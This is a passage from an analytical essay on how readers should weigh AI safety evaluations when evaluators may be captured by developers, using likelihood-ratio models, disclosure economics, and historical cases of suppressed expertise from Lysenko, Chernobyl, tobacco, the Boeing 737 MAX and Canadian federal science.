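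The result is different under shared capture, where one influence captures all the evaluators or none. For example, all five might need the same developer's permission to publish. With a 30% chance of shared capture, a safe system gets five reassuring verdicts with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9⁵, or 0.713, and a dangerous one gets them with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1⁵, or just over 0.300. The ratio is about 2.4, lower than for a single report.

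| Evaluators who all report "low risk" | Ratio if each is captured separately | Ratio if all are captured or none is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 100 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 100 million | 1.3 |

When evaluators may all be captured together, a second reassuring report slightly strengthens the case that a system is safe, and each further one weakens it. Honest evaluators make mistakes, so five of them will all call a safe system safe only 59% of the time, whereas captured evaluators always will. As more evaluators agree, honest agreement becomes a less likely explanation, and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. After five reassuring verdicts, a reader who began with even odds that the system was safe should think shared capture 59% likely, up from 30%.

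*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works out this effect for police line-ups. It uses experiments in which people watched a simulated crime and then tried to pick out the culprit. Witnesses missed the culprit 48% of the time, and the paper estimates that they would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. It then assumes that a few line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that witnesses at those line-ups choose the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

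The bias can matter even when it is very rare. If it affects 1% of line-ups and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. If it affects only one line-up in 10,000, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three.

A line-up can be biased without anyone intending it, and AI evaluations can share a failure in the same way. Five honest evaluators might all use a public test whose answers were in the model's training data. Their agreement would then be as uninformative as if the developer had dictated it. A reader setting c should therefore include shared mistakes as well as shared capture.

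### Dissenters, real and token

A single dissenting verdict can make the reassuring ones more credible. Suppose that four of the five evaluators report "low risk" and one reports "high risk". If captured groups never include a dissenter, this group can't be captured, and the reader can take all five verdicts at face value. Four verdicts for safety and one against, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, give a combined ratio of 9 × 9 × 9, or 729, in favour of safety. From even odds, the four-to-one split makes the system 99.9% likely to be safe, compared with only 70% for unanimous reassurance.

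This happens only when capture is shared. If each evaluator has a separate 30% chance of being captured, the dissenter's independence is no evidence that the other four are independent. The combined ratio then drops from 100 to about 4.4, because the dissenter's alarm counts in full and each reassurance contributes a factor of only 2.5. How to interpret a dissenting report therefore depends on whether an influence strong enough to capture the others would also have silenced the dissenter.

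The figure of 729 also depends heavily on assuming that captured groups never show dissent. A developer or ministry that understood this reasoning could tolerate one critic for appearances. The next table assumes a 30% chance of shared capture and varies how often a captured group has exactly one token dissenter, whether or not the system is safe.

| Captured groups that show one token dissenter | Ratio of a four-to-one split in favour of "low risk" |
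|---|---|
| None | 729 |
| 1 in 100 | 70 |
| 1 in 10 | 8.6 |
| Half | 2.5 |
| All | 1.8 |

If one captured group in a hundred tolerates a critic, a split verdict loses nine tenths of its value as evidence. If half do, it is worth about as much as a single report from a questionable evaluator. Dissent is reassuring about the group only if the dissenter had something the group's backers would have wanted to suppress, such as the full test data or a failure that nobody else had reported. When everyone expects a critic to object and the objections do the developer no harm, the dissent is poor evidence that the others were free to speak.

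Under classical Jewish law, the Sanhedrin, a court that usually had 23 judges in capital cases, had to acquit a defendant whom every judge condemned. Gunn and colleagues argue that this rule had a sound statistical basis, because so much agreement suggested that something had gone wrong with the trial. They admit that real judges talk to each other, and that they arbitrarily assumed each judge in a biased trial has a 95% chance of voting to convict. At that rate, if the judges voted independently, a biased court would have exactly one dissenter about 37% of the time and none about 31% of the time. A rule that required only one dissenter would therefore have let many biased verdicts through.

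### What Condorcet's theorem requires

The best-known argument for trusting large groups goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If the voters are independent and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

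Independence here means that, given the correct answer, one voter's vote doesn't help predict how the others will vote. Voters can fail this condition without ever meeting. For example, jurors in separate rooms who have all seen the same misleading photograph will tend to make the same mistake.

When evaluators are captured by the same influence, their errors are no longer independent, which limits how reliable their majority verdict can be. Five independent evaluators who are each right 90% of the time will reach the correct majority verdict 99% of the time. But if there is a 30% chance that all five are captured and would call a dangerous system safe, the majority will recognise a dangerous system at most 70% of the time. Adding more evaluators under the same influence can't raise that limit.

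When evaluators are captured separately, their verdicts remain independent, but Condorcet's other condition, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, can fail. It fails for dangerous systems once c exceeds four ninths, and a majority vote then becomes less reliable as the group grows. A reader who knows this can still learn from the votes by checking whether more evaluators raised the alarm than would be expected for a safe system, but a reader who simply follows the majority is likely to judge a dangerous system safe.

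Other theorists have doubted that large groups work as well as Condorcet's theorem implies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, some later theorems show that a fairly small group can be best, or that even a very large one can remain fallible. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* (2016) argues that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. This tension is acute for AI evaluators because they need close access to a model to test it well, and the developer that grants the access then has influence over all of them.

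### When no report appears

Readers also have to interpret what an evaluator leaves out. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who knows several facts about a product and earns more the more the customer buys. The salesman can hide facts but can't lie about them, perhaps because the law forbids false advertising. Milgrom proved that if the customer thinks about the salesman's motives, the salesman will end up disclosing everything relevant.

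An AI developer with a safety score between 1 and 10 would be in a similar position. A developer with a 10 would publish it. Readers who saw no score would then infer that it was 9 or lower, so a developer with a 9 would publish too, to avoid being mistaken for something worse. The same reasoning applies to an 8, a 7, and so on, until only a developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing. Readers can then assume that an unpublished score is the lowest possible, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism".

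Milgrom's proof is shorter. The salesman can always reveal everything, so whatever they report must leave the customer's estimate of the product at least as high as the full facts would. But a rational customer's estimates are correct on average, so they can't be too high in some cases without being too low in others. Since they are never too low, they must match the facts every time.

In a variation on the model, the customer can take in only a few facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The customer then assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. If readers know that a developer ran thirty tests but published only five results, they could likewise assume that the other twenty-five are probably no better than the weakest of the five.

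These results hold only if the customer knows what is missing. Milgrom pointed out that the customer in the model can, in effect, check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Nobody can check whether an AI developer has reported everything if evaluations take place in secret. A missing report might mean that the result was bad or that no evaluation happened.

Economists have since studied this problem. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news, and managers disclose only part of what they know. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that sellers with bad enough information can pass for sellers who have none. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar problem with tests that are sometimes inconclusive.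 A seller can stay silent about a bad result, and the customer may assume the test was inconclusive. AI evaluations are often inconclusive, so this explanation for silence will usually be plausible.

In the single-evaluator model, suppose that an independent evaluator may have tested a system, and that the developer publishes a "low risk" verdict but suppresses a "high risk" one. If everyone knows that the evaluation took place, silence is 9 times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. A published "high risk" verdict has the same ratio, so suppressing it achieves nothing. The ratio for silence falls to 1.7 if there was only an even chance of an evaluation, and to 1.1 if the chance was one in ten. A developer that wants to be able to hide a bad result therefore has a reason to keep the evaluation itself secret, and the public gains from knowing which evaluations have begun,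 even before anyone knows the results.

People also tend to be less suspicious of silence than Milgrom's customer. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had pairs of people play a simple disclosure game. The players with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Without repeated feedback, many of their partners were not sceptical enough about the withheld information. The public gets hardly any such feedback about AI evaluations, because people rarely find out what a missing report contained.

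Favourable results from weak tests can count against a system when no strong test has been reported. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) derives cases in which one more successful weak experiment should lower confidence in a hypothesis. Many weak results suggest that people were interested enough to try stronger experiments too, so the absence of a strong result is worrying. If a developer publishes a dozen quick, favourable tests of whether its model deceives people, but no thorough one, it should expect readers to wonder whether it also ran a thorough test and withheld a bad result.

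### Misleading people with honest results

Suppression does more harm when a developer can choose among several reports. Suppose that five independent evaluators test a system in secret, each of them right 90% of the time, and that the developer publishes one "low risk" verdict if it gets any. The developer will almost certainly get one if the system is safe, but it will also get one 41% of the time if the system is dangerous, because any of the five evaluators may make an honest mistake. The published verdict is therefore only about 2.4 times as likely for a safe system as for a dangerous one. That ratio is almost the same as for an evaluator with a 30% chance of being captured, even though the evaluator who wrote the published report was honest.

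*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model based on the tobacco industry to study whether this kind of selection can work on people who reason well. In 1954 the industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking, some of it by independent scientists.

In their model, scientists compare two treatments. One works half the time, and the other works slightly more often, though nobody knows this at the start. The scientists test the treatment they believe is better, share their results and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Policy makers run no tests, but each listens to some of the scientists. A propagandist reads all the scientists' results and shows the policy makers only those that favour the worse treatment.

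Every result in the model is real and no scientist is biased, yet in many runs the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. The propagandist uses studies that point the wrong way by chance. If the better treatment works 55% of the time, about 26% of studies with ten patients will make it look worse than the alternative. With 100 patients that falls to about 13%, and with 1,000 patients it is less than one in a thousand. Consistent with this, Weatherall and colleagues found that large studies protected the policy makers, as did a large difference between the treatments.

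Listening to more scientists also helped policy makers. Adding scientists to the field often didn't help, because if each policy maker still listened to the same number, the extra scientists mostly gave the propagandist more misleading results to share. The same could happen as AI evaluation grows. If hundreds of small groups test each new model and most readers see only a handful of reports, anyone who wants to make the model look safe, or dangerous, will have plenty of honest reports to choose from.

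The paper also describes a propagandist who pays for new studies and publishes only the favourable ones. The propagandist always does best by splitting the budget into the smallest possible studies. If the budget covers 1,000 patients, a single large study would probably reveal the truth, whereas 1,000 studies of one patient each would yield hundreds of apparent failures that the propagandist could publicise. If the party that paid for safety tests also decided which to release, a claim based on many small tests deserves more suspicion than one based on a single large test.

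Journalists can cause a milder form of the problem without meaning to mislead anyone. In another version of the model, policy makers learned only from a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round. They still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist picked two results at random, and balanced reporting never did better. A news story that quotes one reassuring and one alarming evaluator gives readers little idea of how many evaluators hold each view.

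The model shows that selective sharing can deceive people, but it probably overstates how easily wary people would be deceived. Its policy makers treat every result as part of a fair sample, even when it comes from the propagandist, and may count the same study twice. When the authors prevented double-counting, the pattern remained but the propagandist had less effect. They suggest that policy makers might adjust for the possibility that someone has filtered their evidence. A reader makes this kind of adjustment by giving a favourable report a ratio of 2.4 because the developer may have chosen it from five.

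### Choosing the scientists instead of the results

An interested party can also influence a field earlier, by choosing whose research to fund. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, give the example of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle measured whether the drugs made heartbeats more regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good.

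Drug companies funded researchers who used the quick method. Those researchers published more and gained influential posts, and their method became standard even among researchers without industry money. When Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989, a large trial showed that the drugs sharply increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

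Morganroth held his views before the companies funded him, so he could honestly say that their money hadn't changed his mind. Researchers who disagreed with him regularly attended conferences, but the organisers of an important meeting about how regulators should judge the drugs left them off the programme. Visible dissent therefore didn't show that the field was unbiased.

Holman and Bruner built a model in which researchers use different methods, some of which make an inferior drug look better than it is. Industry gives extra money to researchers who use those methods, which lets them run more experiments and train more newcomers. The money doesn't change any researcher's beliefs directly, yet even modest funding made the community much less likely to settle on the better treatment. The effect disappeared when everyone started with the same method, because industry then had nothing to select.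 AI evaluators also use different methods, and developers largely decide which evaluators get access. A developer could favour evaluators whose tests tend to find few problems, without asking anyone to change a result.

This makes c harder to interpret. An evaluator chosen for its lenient method may be incorruptible, so a reader who asks only whether it would give in to pressure will set c too low. It is better to count this kind of selection as capture, since the verdict would probably have been "low risk" in either case.

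Holman and Bruner's earlier paper, *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (2015), models a drug company that reports a slightly inflated success rate for its inferior drug and never changes its position. The company kept drawing doctors back to the drug, because whenever they all gave up on it, the company was the only source of new data about it. In one version with six doctors, they prescribed the better drug 42% of the time when they could share results only through a limited network, and 63% of the time when every doctor could share results with every other.

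Doctors did better still when they could learn whom to trust. In these simulations, they gave less weight to sources whose results clashed with what they already believed. In one case, doctors in a fixed network almost never came to prescribe the better drug, while those who could adjust their trust prescribed it 80% of the time. Large distortions were easiest to catch. Small ones could survive because the company had helped shape the beliefs that some doctors used to judge its data. AI evaluators who learned most of what they know about a model from its developer would have the same difficulty.

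### Where a value for c could come from

Readers have to estimate c from indirect evidence, such as a comparison between evaluators who depend on an interested party and evaluators who don't. In the cancer-drug research that Goldman cited, studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions nearly eight times as often as studies sponsored by companies. If the drugs were equally good on average, and captured studies never reached unfavourable conclusions, only about one company-sponsored study in eight was free to reach one, which would put c at about 0.87. In the single-evaluator model, a favourable verdict would then have a ratio of just 1.1.

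That estimate is probably too high, because the drugs may not have been equally good. Figures without a comparison group are even harder to use. Holman and Bruner mention a review of 56 arthritis drug trials funded by the drugs' makers, all of which found the funder's drug at least as good as its rival. To calculate c from this result, one would need to know how many of the 56 would have been favourable under independent sponsors.

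An evaluator's record can also help a reader estimate c, the probability that it is captured. Suppose a reader starts with c at 0.1, and the evaluator then rates five different systems "low risk" in a row. If half of all systems are dangerous, an independent evaluator would do this only about 3% of the time, so the reader should raise c to 0.78. If 90% of systems are safe, the same run is fairly normal, and c should rise only to about 0.23. A long run of reassuring reports is therefore stronger evidence of capture when more of the systems were likely to be dangerous.

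A published alarm lowers c. In a literal reading of the model, c would fall to zero, but evaluators can change. One that criticised a small developer last year may be unable to criticise its largest client today. The terms of its current contract, including who pays and whether it needs permission to publish, are often better evidence about its next report than its past criticism is.

Someone who can't decide between two values of c can use their average for a single report. If 0.1 and 0.5 seem equally likely, the right ratio is 2.5, the one for 0.3. For several reports, using the average overstates the evidence, even if the evaluators have no shared influence. Suppose five evaluators are captured separately, but the reader doesn't know whether the industry's rate of capture is 0.1 or 0.5. Five reassuring verdicts then have a combined ratio of about 28, not the 100 that the average would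 give, because each verdict makes the higher rate more likely.

Many decisions don't require a precise value of c. Suppose the hospital manager will use an AI system only if it is at least 80% likely to be safe. Starting from even odds, that requires a likelihood ratio of 4, which a reassuring verdict provides only if c is below about 0.14. The manager would reject the system whether c is 0.3 or 0.6, but would accept it if c is 0.1 and reject it if c is 0.2.

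The starting odds can matter just as much. A manager who already thought the system was 90% likely to be safe, and wanted to be 95% sure, could accept the verdict with c as high as 0.38. A manager who started at even odds and wanted to be equally sure would need a ratio of 19. No single verdict from a 90% accurate evaluator could provide that, even with no chance of capture, so this manager would need a better test or an additional evaluator whom the same developer can't influence.

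## Historical cases in which expert knowledge was suppressed

Studying institutions that hid bad news can show how an evaluator might do the same. Five well-documented cases are Soviet genetics, the reactor design used at Chernobyl, tobacco, the Boeing 737 MAX and Canadian government science. The same questions apply to each: what competent people knew, who held the credentials, why the knowledge didn't reach others, what an outsider could have noticed, and what ended the suppression.

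The most extreme form is a suppressed consensus, in which most competent people in a field share a view but cannot state it, or the public cannot hear it. Only Soviet genetics clearly fits. At Chernobyl and Boeing, a few insiders had the relevant knowledge. The evidence against tobacco was public, and the industry worked to cast doubt on it. Canadian scientists reported widespread restrictions, but nobody knows what findings the public missed.

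### Soviet genetics under Lysenko

In the 1920s, geneticists abroad respected the work of their Soviet colleagues. One of the field's leaders, Nikolai Vavilov, collected seeds in about 50 countries and became president of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences. Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist, came to reject the idea of genes and claimed that plants could pass on changes caused by their surroundings. Geneticists said that new crop varieties would take four or five years, but Lysenko promised them to a hungry country in two or three.

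Lysenko made his name by chilling seeds before sowing them, which he said would greatly increase harvests. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) reports that by 1935 the method had proved laborious and even harmful, because fewer seeds sprouted. Lysenko blamed the failure on enemies, which suited Stalin.

Vavilov's official posts then went to Lysenko. Vavilov lost the academy's presidency in 1935, and Lysenko took it in 1938. Between 1936 and 1938 the state shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members on false charges. In June 1939 Lysenko and his ideologist, Isai Prezent, complained to the prime minister that Vavilov was trying to make it look as if the country persecuted science. The complaint led to Vavilov's arrest in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943. Lysenko took over Vavilov's Institute of Genetics.

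Even so, biologists went on teaching genetics and criticising Lysenko for several more years. On 29 November 1947 four of them publicly replied to one of his articles. They were too late, because Lysenko had appealed to Stalin in October and Stalin had promised him the party's support.

The academy met in Moscow from 31 July to 7 August 1948, before an audience of about 700. Stalin had personally reviewed Lysenko's opening speech. Eight of the 56 other speakers defended genetics research. In his closing statement, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had examined and approved his report. Three of the eight recanted at once, and the rest did so later, except Joseph Rapoport. The party expelled him, and he could not return to science for about ten years.

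Before the closing statement, eight scientists openly contradicted the president of their academy, and anyone who left at that point might reasonably have thought that the debate was free. Their dissent was sincere, but it was poor evidence about the institution because the decision had already been made elsewhere.

In autumn 1948 alone, 127 teachers lost their jobs, including 66 professors. The head of a later Academy of Sciences commission estimated that several thousand people in total were dismissed, demoted or removed from leadership. Officials also destroyed textbooks and stocks of mutant organisms. Some scientists survived by pretending to agree with Lysenko. Pavel Luk'ianenko had bred a high-yield wheat by genetic methods but told the session that his work rested on Lysenko's doctrine. Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist who headed the USSR Academy of Sciences, publicly accepted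 Lysenko's ideas as correct but wrote in his diary, "Everything is so sad and shameful".

Soviet scientists had to make these endorsements, so a foreigner could not tell from them what the scientists believed. Harvests were better evidence of whether Lysenko's techniques worked. He promised Stalin 15,000 kilograms of wheat per hectare when ordinary fields produced 700 to 800, or about 2,000 in exceptionally good conditions. Farm workers could see that his techniques failed without understanding heredity, and after Stalin's death in 1953 many wrote to the authorities to report it.

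Geneticists abroad were another source. Hermann Muller, the president of an international congress held in Stockholm a few weeks before the Moscow session, told the congress that the fight against Lysenkoism was one of the main tasks of the world's scientists. But Japanese specialists discussed Lysenko's ideas seriously until the mid-1950s, partly because they lacked a clear account of what had happened in Moscow. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, people's assessments of the session depended mainly on their politics and their country's position in the Cold War.

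Soviet genetics recovered slowly. In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter asking the party to end Lysenko's domination of biology. They included physicists and the heads of the nuclear and space programmes, whom the state could not easily dismiss. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but went on advising Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev. From 1956, geneticists could work in new laboratories, some of them inside physics institutes. Genetics fully returned to teaching and research only after Khrushchev fell in 1964. The official who had chaired the 1948 session ran the academy from 1965 to 1978, and criticising Lysenko remained risky until the mid-1980s.

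### The RBMK reactor

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design with two dangerous features. In some conditions, extra steam in the cooling water sped up the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. The emergency shutdown system could also speed up the reaction. Each shutdown rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons, with water below the graphite. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there briefly accelerated.

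In 1975, an accident at the Leningrad nuclear plant showed that a local power surge could damage the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. The best account of who knew this is the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7 after the group of nuclear safety experts who wrote it. INSAG-7 reports that Chernobyl's operators did not know the nature or causes of the Leningrad accident, and attributes this to a lack of communication between the organisations that ran the plants.

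The designers told the plants about the rod fault before the accident but did not correct it. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the fault in 1983. The chief design engineer informed the other RBMK plants and announced that design changes would follow, but never made them. He also recommended new operating rules, which the plants never adopted. Many people seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise, and everyone apparently forgot about the fault.

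Operators could also know a safety rule without knowing the reason for it. After the Leningrad accident, the authorities required operators to get the chief engineer's permission to continue with less than the equivalent of 26 control rods in the core, and to shut down below 15. Nuclear Engineering International explains that staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the rule was meant to spread power evenly. They didn't know that the steam effect grew much stronger when few rods were in the core. On the night of the accident, the Chernobyl operators let the number fall below 15.

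The designers and the Kurchatov Institute, which provided the project's scientific direction, were best placed to understand the danger. The regulator was not independent of them. Until 1984, the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

Deliberate concealment is clearer after the Chernobyl accident. By early June 1986, reports to the Soviet government commission had identified design defects and breaches of safety standards. In August, Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that an unlikely combination of violations by the operators had caused the accident. They described the steam effect but left out the control rod fault. Some of the supposed violations were not violations. For example, the experts said the rules forbade running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts, but they did not.

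The international experts found the explanation plausible and did not look for another. They were competent and had no stake in the Soviet nuclear industry, but nearly all their information about the accident came from Soviet officials. Their first report, in September 1986, therefore spread the Soviet account and gave it the authority of an independent body.

Outsiders had some clues. While the Vienna meeting was still being reported, analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* called the steam effect decisive. Other analysts tried to reproduce the explosion from the Soviet figures and found that steam alone often couldn't explain such a fast surge, so they looked for an additional cause and suggested the control rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987.

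The repairs to other RBMK reactors also suggested that the design was partly at fault. Engineers replaced the control rods with ones that left no water at the bottom, cut their insertion time from 18 seconds to 12, and added 24 fast-acting rods to each reactor. In 1991, a Soviet commission led by N. A. Shteynberg pointed out that such extensive changes didn't fit the official explanation that only the staff were at fault.

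In its 1992 report, the international group used the commission's findings to shift much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design. The group still considered some of the operators' critical actions very badly judged. The original Soviet account was misleading largely because it gave a partly true account of the operators' mistakes and omitted the design fault that made those mistakes so much more dangerous.

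### Tobacco

The tobacco industry tried to make experts appear divided because it could not silence them. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* traces the medical evidence to a 1939 paper in which the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey linked smoking to lung cancer. A major article in an American medical journal confirmed the link in 1950. In 1964 the US Surgeon General issued a heavily publicized report on the dangers of smoking.

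In 1954 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. The newspaper advertisement announcing it, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", promised to support research into tobacco and health. Hill had persuaded them to fund science rather than shun it, because the money would help them find and amplify scientists who doubted that smoking caused disease.

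*Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts that the tobacco industry's research committee hired a scientist with real credentials, Robert Hockett, as its associate scientific director. He had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation. The National Cancer Institute also invited tobacco representatives to help plan its programme for a less hazardous cigarette, because they knew more about the product and the institute assumed that they wanted a safer one. AI evaluators who need a developer's technical help are in a similar position, though needing that help doesn't show that the developer means to mislead them.

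Readers who only checked whether the people on each side were qualified would have thought the scientific dispute over smoking was genuine. Many of the doubters may have been sincere. What the tobacco companies themselves knew was harder to see until whistleblowers and lawsuits brought out internal documents. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* describes how these documents showed that the industry knew smoking was dangerous and nicotine addictive. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* reports that company lawyers helped manage the industry's research.

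Researchers published the first study of these documents in 1995. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning paper for a large British company, which showed that tobacco companies knew voluntary agreements on marketing and labelling did not work. The companies promoted these agreements to prevent effective laws and gain credibility with governments. A company's willingness to accept voluntary rules is therefore weak evidence that it wants to be safe.

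Outsiders had one good clue from the beginning, because the committee's name identified it with the tobacco industry until it became the Council for Tobacco Research. Someone who discounted industry-funded research would have found much less disagreement among the rest. Unlike a Soviet citizen in 1949, an American in 1964 could hear the consensus from public health officials, but it was hard to recognise as a consensus.

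Lawsuits ended the arrangement after 44 years. A 1998 settlement required the companies to dissolve the council and two related bodies. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major cigarette companies had formed an illegal "enterprise" and barred them from recreating those bodies in another form.

The tobacco case also shows the danger of siding with dissenters by reflex. A powerful industry backed the dissenters, and a reader who assumed that mainstream scientists were suppressing them would have wrongly dismissed the evidence that smoking kills.

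### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down despite the crew's efforts to counter it. Before the first crash, Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft as safe. It left much of the checking to "authorised representatives", Boeing employees who act for the FAA while Boeing pays and manages them. House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) sets out what some of them knew:

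- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot needed more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed to the plan.
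- In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS could misbehave if a single sensor failed. A representative also raised concerns in 2016 about repeated activation. Colleagues did not deal with the concerns properly, and the FAA did not hear about them.

In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that made MCAS, an automated flight-control function on the 737 MAX, more powerful. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first 737 MAX crash. Investigators could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

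Much of this withholding was legal. Boeing had no duty to give the FAA the simulator result, and the investigators accepted that some of the representatives' omissions broke no rule. After the first crash, a draft FAA review found that Boeing had complied with the regulations on MCAS, which the committee's staff took as evidence that the regulations were inadequate. Likewise, an evaluator may correctly report that an AI developer met every requirement even though its system is unsafe.

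Boeing had measured the pressure on its representatives in an internal survey in November 2016. More than 520 of them and their colleagues in the certification unit took part. Of the representatives who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure (four fifths of them more than once), and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. When Congress asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the survey, he emphasised that 97% understood how to report undue pressure, but people can know how to report it without feeling safe to do so.

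The Senate Commerce Committee heard from a man named Kucera who had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing the same engines to pass. These two roles could be hard to reconcile, though perceived pressure doesn't prove that anyone changed a finding.

The problem extended into the FAA. In a draft survey from February 2020, 49% of responding staff believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% gave fear of retribution as a reason people didn't report them. FAA officials described cases in which managers overruled the agency's own technical experts and sided with Boeing. The House Transportation Committee called this regulatory capture in a report written only by its Democratic staff, so readers should treat that label with more caution than the internal documents behind it.

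Passengers had almost no way to discover the fault in the Boeing 737 MAX before the first crash. They could have learned that Boeing employees did much of the certification, but that had also been true of aircraft that flew safely for decades. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA quickly blamed the pilots. After the second, authorities in China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did so on 13 March 2019.

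The pressure continued after the crashes exposed the fault. In June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure on certification staff (Claims Journal, 2020). A later Senate investigation found that the agency was still looking into the problem.

Ed Pierson, one of the best-known Boeing whistleblowers, may have been right about the company without having found the cause of the two 737 MAX crashes. As a senior manager at the 737 factory, he warned in June 2018 that overwork and haste were making the aircraft unsafe, and asked Boeing to pause production. He knew nothing about the design of MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes. The investigators agreed that Boeing had put its schedule before safety but found no evidence that the production problems Pierson reported had contributed to either crash.

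### Canadian federal scientists

The Canadian case is the mildest of the five and has the best figures. In 2007 the environment ministry began requiring scientists to arrange all media interviews through communications staff. Journalists later reported that officials had stopped government scientists from discussing published research, including a study of salmon in *Science* and one of the ozone layer in *Nature*. Media officers followed scientists around at a polar research conference in Montreal in 2012.

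In June 2013 the scientists' union, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), commissioned a survey of its members. Of the 15,398 members invited, 4,069 (about 26%) responded. PIPSC published the results in *The Big Chill* (2013).

| Statement or experience | 2013 survey |
|---|---|
| Not allowed to speak freely to the media about their work | 90% |
| Could not publicly share concerns about a harmful decision without fearing censure or retaliation | 86% |
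| Aware of cases where political interference had compromised health, safety or the environment | 50% |
| Prevented from answering a question from the public or media in the past five years | 37% |
| Often or sometimes asked, for non-scientific reasons, to leave out or alter information in a government document | 24% |

The 90% figure describes a rule, and many employers have rules about talking to journalists. Most of the scientists (61%) thought that the government should usually share findings but with restrictions in some cases, such as national security. The 50% who knew about political interference may include many who had heard about the same few incidents.

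The 24% is the most serious figure because these people had been asked to change what a document said. But the question covered requests from businesses, campaigners and other departments as well as from the scientists' superiors. The figure for requests from managers and political staff alone was 19%. However, the 24% excludes another 19% who said they had "rarely" received such requests from any source the question covered.

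The union gave a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, which doesn't account for the possibility that angry scientists were more likely to respond. Even if none of the scientists who ignored the survey had ever been asked to alter information, the 24% would still represent nearly 1,000 scientists, or 6% of those invited. The union also had a stake in the results, since it represents these scientists in disputes with the government.

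Journalists could have noticed the restrictions from the delays, the refusals and the officials sitting in on interviews, while the public would have noticed only that government scientists appeared less often in the news. Neither group could tell which findings were missing, and the survey couldn't show this either.

The restrictions became an issue in the 2015 election. The new government announced that scientists could speak to the media, and in December 2016 it agreed to contracts that recognised their right to do so. PIPSC's *Defrosting Public Science* describes a second survey in 2017. The share of scientists who said they could not speak freely had fallen from 90% to 53%, and the share who feared censure or retaliation had fallen from 86% to 73%.

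Other improvements are harder to interpret. In the later survey, 20% said they had been prevented from answering a question, compared with 37% in 2013. But the 2013 survey covered five years and the later one less than two, so the rate may not have fallen. Some scientists said middle managers were carrying on as before, and one wrote that their director seemed not to have "gotten the memo".

### The cases side by side

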